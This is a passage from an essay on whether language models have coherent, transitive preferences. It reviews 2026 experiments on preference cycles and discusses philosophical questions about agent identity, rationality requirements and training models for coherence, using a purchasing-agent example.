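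A model's answers may form a cycle for several reasons. The model may have a single ranking and depart from it at random. Its answers may depend on the wording of the question or on which option comes first. It may have several coherent rankings and answer from different ones on different occasions. Or it may have a real cycle in its preferences, as the purchasing agent does. The arguments about contradiction and irrationality concern real cycles, so an experiment is relevant to them only if its design can exclude the other explanations.

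A language model usually draws each answer from a probability distribution, so researchers describe its preferences with probabilities. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, then P(A over B) is 0.7.

### Noise around a single ranking

Suppose a model gives each supplier a score, and random noise disturbs every comparison. The further apart two scores are, the less often noise reverses the answer. If A scores above B and B above C, the widest gap is between A and C, so the model should pick A over C at least as reliably as it picks A over B or B over C. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, requires that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are each at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

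The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives exact figures. If a and b are the scores of A and B, then

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Under this formula, the odds multiply along a chain. If a model picks A over B 60 per cent of the time (odds of 3 to 2) and B over C 70 per cent of the time (odds of 7 to 3), the odds of A over C are 21 to 6, or about 78 per cent. A result of 65 per cent would violate strong stochastic transitivity, but the model would still favour A over C, so its favoured answers wouldn't form a cycle. A violation is evidence against a single ranking with independent noise, but only some violations are cycles.

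Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. In four tasks with fifty items each, the models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each of the 1,225 pairs in a task appeared in four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels. For each model and task, the researchers measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this shortfall with those in 1,000 data sets simulated from a single ranking plus noise. The models' shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case.

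Some of these violations were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Position and wording are harder to exclude. Each item came first half of the time, so a constant preference for the first option would cancel out of the pooled figures. The four wordings might have caused the violations if each produced a different ranking. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, and again found larger shortfalls than noise would produce. A constant preference for the first option could contribute to these narrower results. Neither test excludes an effect of position that varies from pair to pair.

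The simulations also assume that noise affects each item independently. If a model's scores for all the doctors rose and fell together, a single ranking could violate strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a single ranking with correlated noise from several rankings.

### Several coherent rankings

A model could produce a preference cycle even if each answer came from a coherent ranking. For example, it might pick one of three rankings at random, with equal probability, before each comparison.

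| Ranking drawn | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Overall | A over B: 2/3 | B over C: 2/3 | C over A: 2/3 |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would report a cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity also fails because it requires P(A over C) to be at least 2/3, and here it is 1/3. The board where Alice, Bob and Carol vote has the same structure, with one ranking per member.

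Chawla and colleagues propose that language models often choose using several rankings of the options rather than one. They fitted a statistical model that draws one of up to five rankings for each comparison, always with the same probabilities, and sometimes flips a coin instead. They included the coin because language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random. Several rankings usually predicted a held-out fifth of the pairs at least as well as one ranking did, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

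On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ran from 1 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Human answers to the same dilemmas also split into several rankings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the comparisons, spared children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, spared doctors and executives. A crowd has an obvious source of different rankings, because it contains different people. The researchers suggest that a language model acquires them from the millions of authors whose text it learned from and from the many people who rated its answers. (Whether several rankings can belong to one agent is a further question.)

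The factual tasks show that inconsistent answers need not express preferences at all. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted rankings put it third, and the dominant one put it forty-first. Populations can't form a cycle, so if a model says that Denver is larger than Detroit, Detroit larger than Boston and Boston larger than Denver, at least one answer is false. It is much easier to call these judgments contradictory than the purchasing agent's preferences, where a contradiction was hard to establish.

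Several rankings may not fully explain the violations, even though assuming them improves prediction. In eight of the twenty-eight combinations of language model and task, the fitted model had only one ranking, although the earlier test had rejected a single ranking with independent noise in all eight. These include Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas. Unless the fitting procedure missed some rankings, something else must explain the violations in these combinations.

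### A limit on what several rankings can explain

No ranking puts A over B, B over C and C over A, because any two of these exclude the third. Each ranking therefore contains at most two of them. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so for any fixed mixture of rankings,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The three rankings in the table reach this limit exactly. Probabilities of 0.9 for each pick would sum to 2.7, which no fixed mixture of rankings can produce. Adding coin flips to the mixture can't raise the sum above the limit, because three comparisons decided by coin flips sum to only 1.5. The purchasing agent makes each pick every time, so its sum is 3.

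The limit holds only if the mixture is fixed, meaning that a ranking's chance of being used doesn't depend on the question. If the question affects which ranking the model uses, the sum can rise to 3. The purchasing agent is an example, since it ranks two suppliers by punctuality or by price depending on how much their prices differ. Both rankings are coherent, but the agent's choices still form a cycle. Saying that the question selects the ranking explains how the cycle arises but doesn't remove it.

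Irrelevant features of a question can also determine which ranking a model uses. When Tak and colleagues let Qwen3, a small model from Alibaba, reason before answering, it took a gamble if the average payoff exceeded the guaranteed amount and otherwise refused. After a prompt that described fear, it refused almost every gamble. A model could choose consistently both with and without frightening language, yet still give circular answers if a frightening phrase appeared in only one of three comparisons.

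In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether fixed mixtures could reproduce models' answers. They took sentences from an earlier study, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. They asked models which of two violations was worse, covering all 21 pairs of principles. They grouped the sentences into six levels of severity, using people's ratings from the earlier study, and presented each pair in both orders. This gave twelve sets of answers for each of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. All five answered without reasoning first. The researchers read the probability of each answer instead of estimating it from repeated samples, so sampling noise couldn't affect the results.

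In 36 of the sixty sets, the favoured answers contained no cycle and so fitted a single ranking. The model followed a ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted any fixed mixture of rankings. The researchers used a stricter test for this than the limit of 2 on each trio, which is necessary but not sufficient with seven options. They conclude that there is little evidence that the models sample from several rankings.

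This result is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' findings because the two studies tested different claims. Chawla and colleagues showed that several rankings often predict answers better than one does, but they didn't test whether any mixture of rankings could reproduce the answers exactly. A model with five rankings can predict better than a model with one even if both are wrong. The studies also define "random utility" differently. Chawla and colleagues use it to mean one set of scores with independent noise, a model they reject, while Wasson and colleagues use it to cover every fixed mixture of rankings.

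Presentation order is a more serious difficulty. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, so any effect of position remained in the data. Suppose a model has no view about A, B and C but picks whichever comes first 90 per cent of the time. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the three probabilities sum to 2.7. The effect was large in their experiment, where reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad. A model could therefore have a fixed mixture of rankings and still fail the test, because position distorts its answers.

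A model can also fail the mixture test without having a cycle. If it always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, it has no cycle, yet its sum is 2.5, which fails the test. The totals imply that at least 23 of the 36 sets that fitted a single ranking failed the mixture test. The 24 sets that fitted no single ranking are better evidence for cycles, though position could also have produced some of those cycles.

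When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. They call this an artefact of averaging, because for three of the four the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Averaging over six levels of severity can create a ranking that no single set contains, but their average also covered the two orders, which removes a distortion. Averaging only over the two orders, within one level of severity, would show how many of the 24 cycles remain.

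### Position and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, removed the effect of the order in which options appeared before they looked for cycles. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. Every pair was shown in both orders. For seven models with public weights, they read the internal scores that determine the answer, and for the other five they relied mainly on repeated answers. None of the models reasoned before answering.

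The researchers then took sets of three portfolios and checked whether a model that favoured A over B and B over C also favoured A over C. Eleven of the models did so in 95.7 to 100 per cent of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7 per cent. Because Haiku's probabilities came from at most 25 answers per question and presentation, chance may have caused some of its cycles (favouring C over A instead) among portfolios it valued almost equally.

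The models did much worse on two other tests. In one, the two portfolios were identical, so a model should pick each label half the time. It scores 1 if it does and 0 if it always picks the same label. In the other, the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either original. A model scores 1 if the odds of it picking one original over the other stay the same, and its score falls the more they change. The table gives the scores of five of the twelve models.

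| Model | No cycle in a chain of three | Identical portfolios treated alike | Odds unaffected by a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

A model loses nothing by always picking the same label when the portfolios are identical. The inconsistency in the last column is also less serious than it looks. A model would score 0.122 if the extra portfolio changed the odds by a factor of about 15 every time. If the odds in favour of A fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 65 to 1, the model will still almost always pick A. A change of this size reverses the favoured answer only when the model was already fairly close to indifferent.

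Once position is averaged out, these models mostly rank portfolios consistently. The method didn't guarantee this result, because the researchers elicited each comparison separately, and a rule like the purchasing agent's, which switches suddenly at three dollars, would have produced cycles. A simple formula that rewards return and penalizes risk also accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the internal scores of the seven open models. But the test for cycles uses only the favoured answer in each pair, so it can't distinguish a single ranking from a mixture in which one ranking dominates.

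An agent at work usually sees each pair of offers only once, in one order, so the effects of order don't average out. A broker who writes the offers can choose that order. If two contracts are close in value, he may be able to persuade the agent to swap one for the other and then swap back by changing which comes first. The manufacturer would lose the fees even though his agent's preferences don't form a cycle.

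### Larger models and new cases

The best-known claim that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who in 2025 made models choose between pairs of statements describing outcomes. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), they found that the preferences were stable over repeated trials, transitive, and representable by a utility function, and that they became more coherent as models grew larger and more capable. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one score per outcome plus noise. A good fit shows that one ranking summarizes the answers well, but it doesn't show whether a mixture of rankings would explain them better.

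Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and built a "ladder" around each, with three worse versions and three better ones. To give an invented example, a ladder about drinking water might rise from a village with one unreliable well to a village with safe water in every home. Another language model checked that the versions came in the intended order, and 100 ladders passed. They then had each model choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, ten times with the options in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model picked the seven versions on a ladder over one fixed statement. A curve passes if it never falls as the outcome improves.

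| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | Curves that passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and Nano with reasoning did better than GPT-5.4 without it. Size helped less consistently, since Mini did better than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. This is compatible with the results of Mazeika and colleagues, who measured how orderly models' preferences were over a given list of outcomes. Larger models could have more orderly preferences over the list without extending them more reliably to improved versions of those outcomes. Three models from one family are also a small sample for inferring a trend.

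Many of the failures may not be cycles. Suppose a model picks a statement over its rival 90 per cent of the time, but picks an improved version over the same rival only 85 per cent of the time. The curve fails because of a difference of one answer in twenty. If the model also prefers the improved version to the original, it violates strong stochastic transitivity, but it still favours both versions over the rival, so its preferences don't form a cycle. They would form one if the second rate were below 50 per cent, because the model would then prefer the original to the rival, the rival to the improved version, and the improved version to the original. The pass rates don't distinguish between these cases.

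The design balances position, and the researchers removed most of the randomness by making the models give their most likely answer. The design is less able to rule out effects of wording, because each rung is a different sentence. A model might react to an unfamiliar phrase in the fifth rung rather than to the improvement it describes. The checks on the ladders reduce this risk, but they show only that another model recognized the intended order when it compared the rungs.

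Reasoning doesn't remove inconsistency altogether. In the experiments of Chawla and colleagues, several models that reasoned before they answered violated strong stochastic transitivity. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 14B, had the largest effective number of rankings on the moral dilemmas.

### What a person would pay

A purchasing agent also has to estimate what the manufacturer wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences. They asked the models for the most the user would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

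A model's estimates of what a buyer would pay for two options should agree with its answer about what price cut would make him indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that the manufacturer would pay up to $110 for a pallet from A, which costs $104, and up to $107 for one from B, which costs $102. By these estimates, he gains $6 by buying from A and $5 by buying from B, so a $1 cut in B's price should make him indifferent. If the model answers $4 when asked directly how large the cut must be, no single set of valuations fits both answers. In experiments with flights, apartments and hotels, Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this sort, particularly between the two kinds of question.

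The researchers averaged repeated answers to each question, so random noise alone doesn't explain the disagreements. A fixed mixture of coherent valuations doesn't explain them either, because the average of such a mixture, unlike its majority preferences, is always coherent. Suppose half of a model's answers come from a valuation on which A is worth $6 more than B, and half from one on which B is worth $2 more. The average answer about the difference is $2 in A's favour, which is also the difference between the average values of A and B. The wording of the question must therefore have affected the answers, much as the name did when the agent valued supplier A and Norfield Packaging differently.

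These prices are estimates of another person's preferences, so they don't show that the models themselves have preferences, let alone circular ones. But if the manufacturer has a single valuation in dollars, at least one of two conflicting estimates must be wrong. He has reason to care about such errors even if his agent has no preferences of its own, because the agent will act on its estimate of his preferences.

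### From answers to an agent's preferences

Forced choices hide preferential gaps, because a model that can't compare suppliers D and E still has to name one of them. If it names whichever comes first, its answer reflects how it breaks ties, not how it ranks the suppliers. Some of the position effects in these experiments may be tie-breaking of this kind.

The ladders could help to identify gaps in a model's preferences. Suppose a model picks a statement over its rival half of the time, and still does so when the statement improves by one rung and then by two. If the model favors the higher rung when it compares the rungs directly, it is behaving like an agent with a gap rather than an indifferent one. Its curve would be flat apart from chance variation, and the strict test would count a chance dip as incoherence even though the model had reversed no preference.

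The answers also come from isolated questions about imaginary outcomes. No model held a contract, paid a fee or saw its earlier choices, so the experiments don't measure whether a broker could money-pump an agent built on one of these models. Such an agent might do better, because it can consult its records, or worse, because a long task gives irrelevant details more chances to affect its choices.

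GPT-OSS 20B's answers about the athlete, the executive and the old woman are the best candidate for a real cycle in these studies. To confirm it, researchers would have to balance the order of the options, find that the three probabilities sum to more than 2, and get the same result with each wording. The manufacturer could run this test on his purchasing agent by asking fresh copies of it to choose between each pair of suppliers, in both orders and several wordings. The agent would pick A over B, B over C and C over A nearly every time, and that pattern could not come from noise, the order of the options or a fixed mixture of rankings.

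## Whether coherence is a standard an AI agent ought to meet

Suppose the manufacturer runs that test, and fresh copies of his agent pick A over B, B over C and C over A. This is a preference cycle only if the three picks belong to one agent. If three human buyers had each made one of the picks, none of them would be inconsistent. So before asking whether an AI agent ought to be coherent, we have to decide what counts as one agent.

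### What counts as one agent

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that computers use to continue a text. A company may use the same weights in thousands of conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for the mind behind this activity, if there is one. The table applies four of these candidates, and a fifth for agents that keep records, to a model that picks A over C on one occasion and C over A on another.

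| What counts as the agent | Opposed picks in two conversations | Opposed picks in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Inconsistency | Inconsistency |
| The model in one conversation | Disagreement | Change of mind if the later preference replaced the earlier one, otherwise inconsistency |
| A persona in one conversation | Disagreement | Disagreement if the persona changed in between, otherwise as above |
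| A persona in every conversation where it appears | Inconsistency, if the persona is the same | Disagreement if the persona changed in between, otherwise as above |
| A language agent with stored memory | Change of mind if its records replace the earlier preference, otherwise inconsistency | The same |

If the weights are the agent, inconsistency is very common, because one model will play a thrifty buyer for one user and an extravagant buyer for another. Such an agent also can't change its mind during a conversation, because the weights stay the same throughout. The hardware is also a poor candidate for the agent, since successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory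 of a particular conversation.

Jonathan Birch doubts that a single AI participant lasts through even one conversation. He thinks little except the transcript connects one step of a model's processing to the next. If he is right, two choices in the same conversation needn't belong to the same agent. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results and draws on them later. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" before the model had written the first word. The model carried forward this representation, which influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

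Sometimes a company switches models during a conversation. The new model can't use the stored results of the old one, so it builds its own from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a new mind takes over, while Chalmers thinks the same participant continues. If the first model picked A over C and the second picked C over A, Chalmers could call this a change of mind, but Beckmann and Butlin would have to call it a disagreement.

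A persona is a stable character, with broadly coherent values and traits, that a model can adopt. Oscar Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside a model that tracks how much it likes a task. When the model adopts its default helpful assistant persona, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When it adopts an "evil" persona, the same pattern is strong for the phishing email. We could count each persona as an agent and say that two agents disagree about phishing, or we could say that one agent has changed character, like Phineas Gage, the railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain.

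If a persona is the same agent in every conversation where it appears, it can believe contradictory things, because one user might tell it that an event happened and another that it didn't. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this is much stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the two beliefs. That explanation doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, whose copies all read the same price list.

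Stored memory can connect choices in different conversations. A language agent that replaces Monday's ranking with a new one on Wednesday has changed its mind, but one that keeps both and acts on whichever it retrieves is inconsistent. In the simulated town that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, the characters use a language model to decide which memories are relevant, so a ranking can remain in memory without affecting a choice. Such an agent may fail Piper's condition that a chooser must remember its earlier rankings.

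Deciding what counts as one agent requires some evidence of unity besides coherence, such as shared memory. Some philosophers identify agents by looking for the parts of a system whose behaviour a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires would predict. Without some limit, this test would let a defender divide the purchasing agent into three buyers, each with a single preference. No agent would ever count as inconsistent, for the same reason that splitting options finely enough removes every cycle.

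Beckmann and Butlin offer some evidence of this kind from a small experiment on Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. They used a conversation in which the model had come to claim that it was conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they altered only the stored traces of its earlier replies, it called itself a "language model" every time. The persona evidently depended on a causal link to those replies as well as on the words in the transcript.

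The choice between these candidates doesn't matter much for the purchasing agent. Every copy contains the whole rule, so a copy that picked A over B would also have picked C over A if asked. Each copy therefore has all three preferences. The choice matters more for a model that draws a different ranking in each conversation, as the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted would allow. Each conversation could then contain a coherent agent whose ranking differed from those of the agents in other conversations.

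### What the requirement asks for

John Broome, whose argument against moderate Humeans relied on the splitting of options, has also worked out how to state requirements of rationality. Broome places the whole conditional inside the requirement. In this form, transitivity says:

Rationality requires of N that, if N prefers a to b and N prefers b to c, then N prefers a to c.

Philosophers call this a wide-scope requirement, because "requires" applies to the whole "if … then" statement. N can satisfy it by preferring a to c, or by giving up either of the other two preferences. The narrow-scope version says:

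If N prefers a to b and N prefers b to c, then rationality requires of N that N prefers a to c.

The difference matters for an agent that already has a cycle. The purchasing agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Since it prefers A to B and B to C, the narrow-scope version requires it to prefer A to C. The same rule applied to the other two pairs of preferences requires it to prefer B to A and C to B. An agent that obeyed by reversing all three preferences would have a cycle in the opposite direction, and would then be required to reverse them again. The wide-scope version avoids this absurd result because it doesn't single out any preference as the one to change.

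In *The Property of Rationality*, Fink reports Broome's claim that replacing one version with the other doesn't affect who is fully rational. An agent that consistently ranks the suppliers in the order A, B, C satisfies both. The versions differ in what they require of an agent that isn't yet rational.

In *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), Broome asks whether an agent can become coherent by reasoning. On his account, reasoning is a process in which some of an agent's attitudes cause it to acquire another. Suppose the purchasing agent prefers A to B and B to C, and reasons from these to a preference for A over C. It acquires the preference that transitivity requires, but it still prefers C to A. If it continues, it will end up preferring every supplier to every other, like Piper's forgetful Rex. It will then satisfy transitivity but violate asymmetry for all three pairs of suppliers.

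Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, explain this by distinguishing requirements according to their structure. A closedness requirement, such as transitivity, requires an agent with certain attitudes to have another. A consistency requirement, such as asymmetry, forbids having certain attitudes together. They argue that reasoning of Broome's kind can achieve closedness but not consistency. In the purchasing agent's case, this is because its reasoning adds preferences, but it has to give one up to remove the cycle.

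### Which preference to give up

The agent could try to change its preferences as little as possible. niplav represents preferences as arrows between options and looks for the consistent order that requires the fewest added or removed arrows. He also proves that you get the same results by removing the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle, then adding whatever arrows are needed to complete the order.

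Three suppliers can be ranked in six orders. Three of these, A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, require the agent to reverse one preference, and the other three require it to reverse two. The rule of fewest changes therefore leaves a three-way tie, which further comparisons can break. Suppose the agent also prefers A to another supplier, H, and H to C. Its preference for C over A is then part of two cycles, A–B–C and A–H–C, so reversing that preference alone removes both.

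But the repair that changes the fewest preferences may not make the agent a better buyer. Supplier A costs the manufacturer two dollars more per pallet than B and is three percentage points more punctual, and B differs from C by the same amounts. The right order is A–B–C if he values each percentage point at more than about 67 cents a pallet, and C–B–A if he values it at less. If he values it at 50 cents, the agent's cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) contains one correct pick, C over A. The order A–B–C is among the smallest repairs, but it reverses that pick and makes all three wrong. The correct order, C–B–A, is not one of the smallest repairs because it requires reversing the other two picks.

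Knowing how strong the agent's preferences are can help. niplav also considers Hodge decomposition, which gives each option a score so that the differences between scores fit the strengths of the preferences as closely as possible. Suppose the agent would pay 50 cents a pallet to have A instead of B, 50 cents to have B instead of C, and two dollars to have C instead of A. The best-fitting scores put C 50 cents above B, and B 50 cents above A, which is an order that the rule of fewest changes excluded. If all three preferences were equally strong, the scores would be equal and no supplier would rank above another.

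The agent also can't settle the matter by choosing the repair it likes best. Each of the three smallest repairs puts a different supplier first. If the agent judges a repair by which supplier it would then buy from, its preferences among the repairs form the same cycle. It prefers the repair with A first to the one with B first, B first to C first, and C first to A first.

### Whether there is a reason to be coherent

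A requirement can exist without giving anyone a reason to obey it. The rules of chess require a bishop to move diagonally, but that is no reason to play chess. Broome (2007) found no satisfactory argument that a requirement of rationality gives an agent any reason to comply. According to Shackel (2015), in *The Normativity of Rationality*, Broome later accepted that such requirements are always reasons, though he admitted he still had no argument for this. He also thinks other reasons can outweigh them, as they would if believing a contradiction could prevent a war.

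Broome doesn't think a Dutch book supplies the missing argument. If the law didn't require you to pay taxes, you would lose your prudential reason to pay them. But if rationality didn't require credences to add up to 1, you would still have the same reason to avoid losing money to a bookmaker, so that reason doesn't come from the requirement. Shackel objects that this comparison depends on imagining something impossible, since a requirement of rationality can't fail to hold, and philosophers disagree about how to judge what would follow from an impossibility. Even so, Broome's point is useful to the manufacturer, who has a reason to avoid the broker's fees whether or not rationality forbids the cycle.

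Niko Kolodny doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. McHugh and Way, in *Broome on Reasoning*, cite him for the point that psychic tidiness doesn't seem valuable for its own sake. Kolodny suggests that incoherence looks like a fault because at least one of the clashing attitudes lacks good support. If someone believes both that the truck is late and that it isn't, the evidence doesn't support at least one of those beliefs. Once they correct that, they have no further fault for a requirement of coherence to rule out.

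This diagnosis fits the purchasing agent. If each percentage point of punctuality is worth the same to the manufacturer, his priorities rank the suppliers A–B–C or C–B–A, or make all three equally good. None of these results supports all three of the agent's picks, so at least one pick is a mistake about which supplier serves him better. The auditor can find the mistake by asking what punctuality is worth, without mentioning transitivity.

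McHugh and Way similarly think the purpose of reasoning is to reach correct attitudes, and that correct reasoning, other things being equal, leads from correct attitudes to other correct attitudes. If it is correct to prefer one thing to another exactly when it is better, and "better than" is transitive, then an agent that prefers A to B and B to C reasons correctly when it comes to prefer A to C. But an agent that starts with incorrect preferences may reason correctly and reach another incorrect one. Having correct preferences seems worth aiming at in a way that merely having coherent ones doesn't.

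The philosopher Alex Worsnip defends structural requirements against this attempt to do without them, arguing that attitudes can clash even when each has good support. Suppose delivery records show that a truck will be late, but a usually reliable engineer says, wrongly, that those records can't support any conclusion about the truck. The agent might then have good evidence that the truck will be late and also good evidence that it has no such evidence. Believing both would be incoherent, even though each belief has good support. A critic can reply that the engineer's statement weakens the support for the first belief. But if Worsnip is right, checking the support for each attitude separately won't reveal every fault.

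Worsnip also proposes a test of incoherence. Roughly, a set of attitudes is incoherent if having attitudes of those kinds involves being disposed to give up at least one when you see clearly that you have them all. Savage fits, since one of his three preferences disappeared when he looked at them together. The purchasing agent doesn't, because it can read its whole order log and still make the same picks. A defender of the test could say that something blocks the agent's disposition, or that its picks aren't preferences in the full sense. If neither is true, the test implies that preference cycles needn't be incoherent.

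On Worsnip's account, if a combination of attitudes would be incoherent, that is a reason to leave it out of consideration when deliberating. There are eight possible patterns of pairwise picks among three suppliers, and two of them are cycles. An agent deciding what to prefer should therefore choose among the remaining six. Coherence thus plays a role before the agent has made up its mind, but it doesn't determine which of the six patterns is best.

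Shackel thinks coherence matters because it serves other aims. If an agent cares about the right things and has true beliefs, it will do what it ought to do by doing what rationality requires. An agent with bad aims may not. Removing a cycle from the preferences of a purchasing agent that takes bribes might only help it take them more reliably.

### Whether an incoherent agent should want to reform

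Katja Grace expects incoherent agents to face pressure to change, but she also asks why such an agent would consider the change an improvement. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. It will trade two dollars for an apple, then the apple for one dollar, and be content with each trade. By its own standards, losing a dollar is bad, but both trades that led to the loss were fine. Grace asks why the agent should change its preferences because of the first judgement and ignore the second.

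She thinks the inconsistency spreads to the agent's other judgments of value. If the agent considers a loaf of bread worth two dollars, then the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. By following enough of these equivalences, it can conclude that almost anything is worth the same as anything else. Similarly, in classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Such an agent could conclude that becoming more coherent would be an improvement, but it could equally conclude the same about becoming less coherent.

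At first, the purchasing agent's cycle seems too limited to have this effect. Supplier F is more expensive and less punctual than A, B and C. The agent never prefers F to any of them, so no chain of its preferences among the four suppliers puts F above A.

Money creates such a chain. The three swaps imply that the agent prefers A after paying $3 to B after paying $2, and so on back to A with no payment. Written with the total paid in brackets, the chain is

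A ($3) over B ($2), B ($2) over C ($1), and C ($1) over A ($0).

If the agent would accept the same swaps however much it had already paid, the chain continues through A ($6) and A ($9) to A with as large a loss as the broker likes. Eventually the loss is so large that the agent would rather have F and keep its money. By transitivity, it now prefers F ($0) to A ($0), so a small cycle has affected a comparison between two suppliers that previously seemed obvious.

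But the agent would still pick A over F if someone offered it both. It prefers F only in the sense that the preference follows from its other preferences by transitivity, and it doesn't apply transitivity when it chooses. People with contradictory beliefs are similar. When the clerk loads a truck, he believes it is refrigerated, and when he writes the invoice, he believes it isn't. Together these beliefs imply every proposition, but he doesn't come to believe every proposition because he doesn't keep drawing the implications.

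This suggests a partial answer to Grace. If the agent doesn't accept transitivity, the long chain gives it no reason to think that losing $3 is an improvement, and it has only its direct preference to keep the $3. If it does accept transitivity, its preferences already need revision by its own standard. Either way, the case for becoming less coherent is weaker than the case for becoming more coherent. But the direct preference supports only avoiding the loss, which the agent could do by refusing one of the swaps. It might therefore keep its cyclic preferences and still have no complaint by its own standards.

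### Training a model to be coherent

The manufacturer's standards can be stricter. He may want his agent to treat the same suppliers the same way every time, and he can ask for this without claiming that the agent already has a reason to change. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes that developers measure violations of the axioms in a model's choices and penalize them in training. The method needs no correct answers or human ratings because it compares the model's choices only with one another.

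For preferences, Andrews uses a condition called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Suppose the purchasing agent has $12 a day to spend on crates and drums, and more of either is better.

| Day | Price of a crate | Price of a drum | Order | Cost of the other day's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 crates and 5 drums | $9 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 5 crates and 2 drums | $9 |

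On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's order for $9 and spent the other $3 on extra crates or drums. It didn't, so it apparently prefers Monday's order. On Tuesday it could have bought Monday's order and had money left for extras, but it didn't, so it apparently prefers Tuesday's. The axiom forbids this combination. More generally, if the agent's choices rank one order above another, directly or through a chain of choices, the agent must not have bought the second when the first was strictly cheaper. Because the axiom covers chains, it also rules out longer cycles.

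The Critical Cost Efficiency Index measures how serious the violation is. It uses a stricter test of availability, under which an order counts as available only if it cost no more than a given fraction of what the agent spent. The index is the largest fraction at which the choices are consistent (strictly, the upper limit of such fractions). Here the agent spent $12 each time, and the other order would have cost $9, which is 75 per cent of $12. Below that fraction, neither order counts as available when the agent bought the other, so the conflict disappears. The index is therefore 0.75, and the penalty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

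A developer would repeatedly generate many sets of prices and budgets, ask the model how it would spend the money, and calculate the penalty. He could then combine the penalty with his other training signals. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from a finite set of budgets satisfy the axiom if and only if some utility function could have produced them. So if a model's choices satisfy the axiom, no further test of those choices can show that the model wasn't maximizing utility.

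The index can equal 1, giving no penalty, even when the choices violate the axiom, if an order that the agent passed over would have cost exactly what it spent. Andrews proves that this happens with probability zero if the developer draws each day's prices independently from continuous distributions, the agent always spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that day's prices and budget. He proves a similar result for choices under uncertainty, where his penalty is zero exactly when one set of probabilities and one suitable utility function fit all the choices. Andrews reports no experiment in which he trained a model with these penalties.

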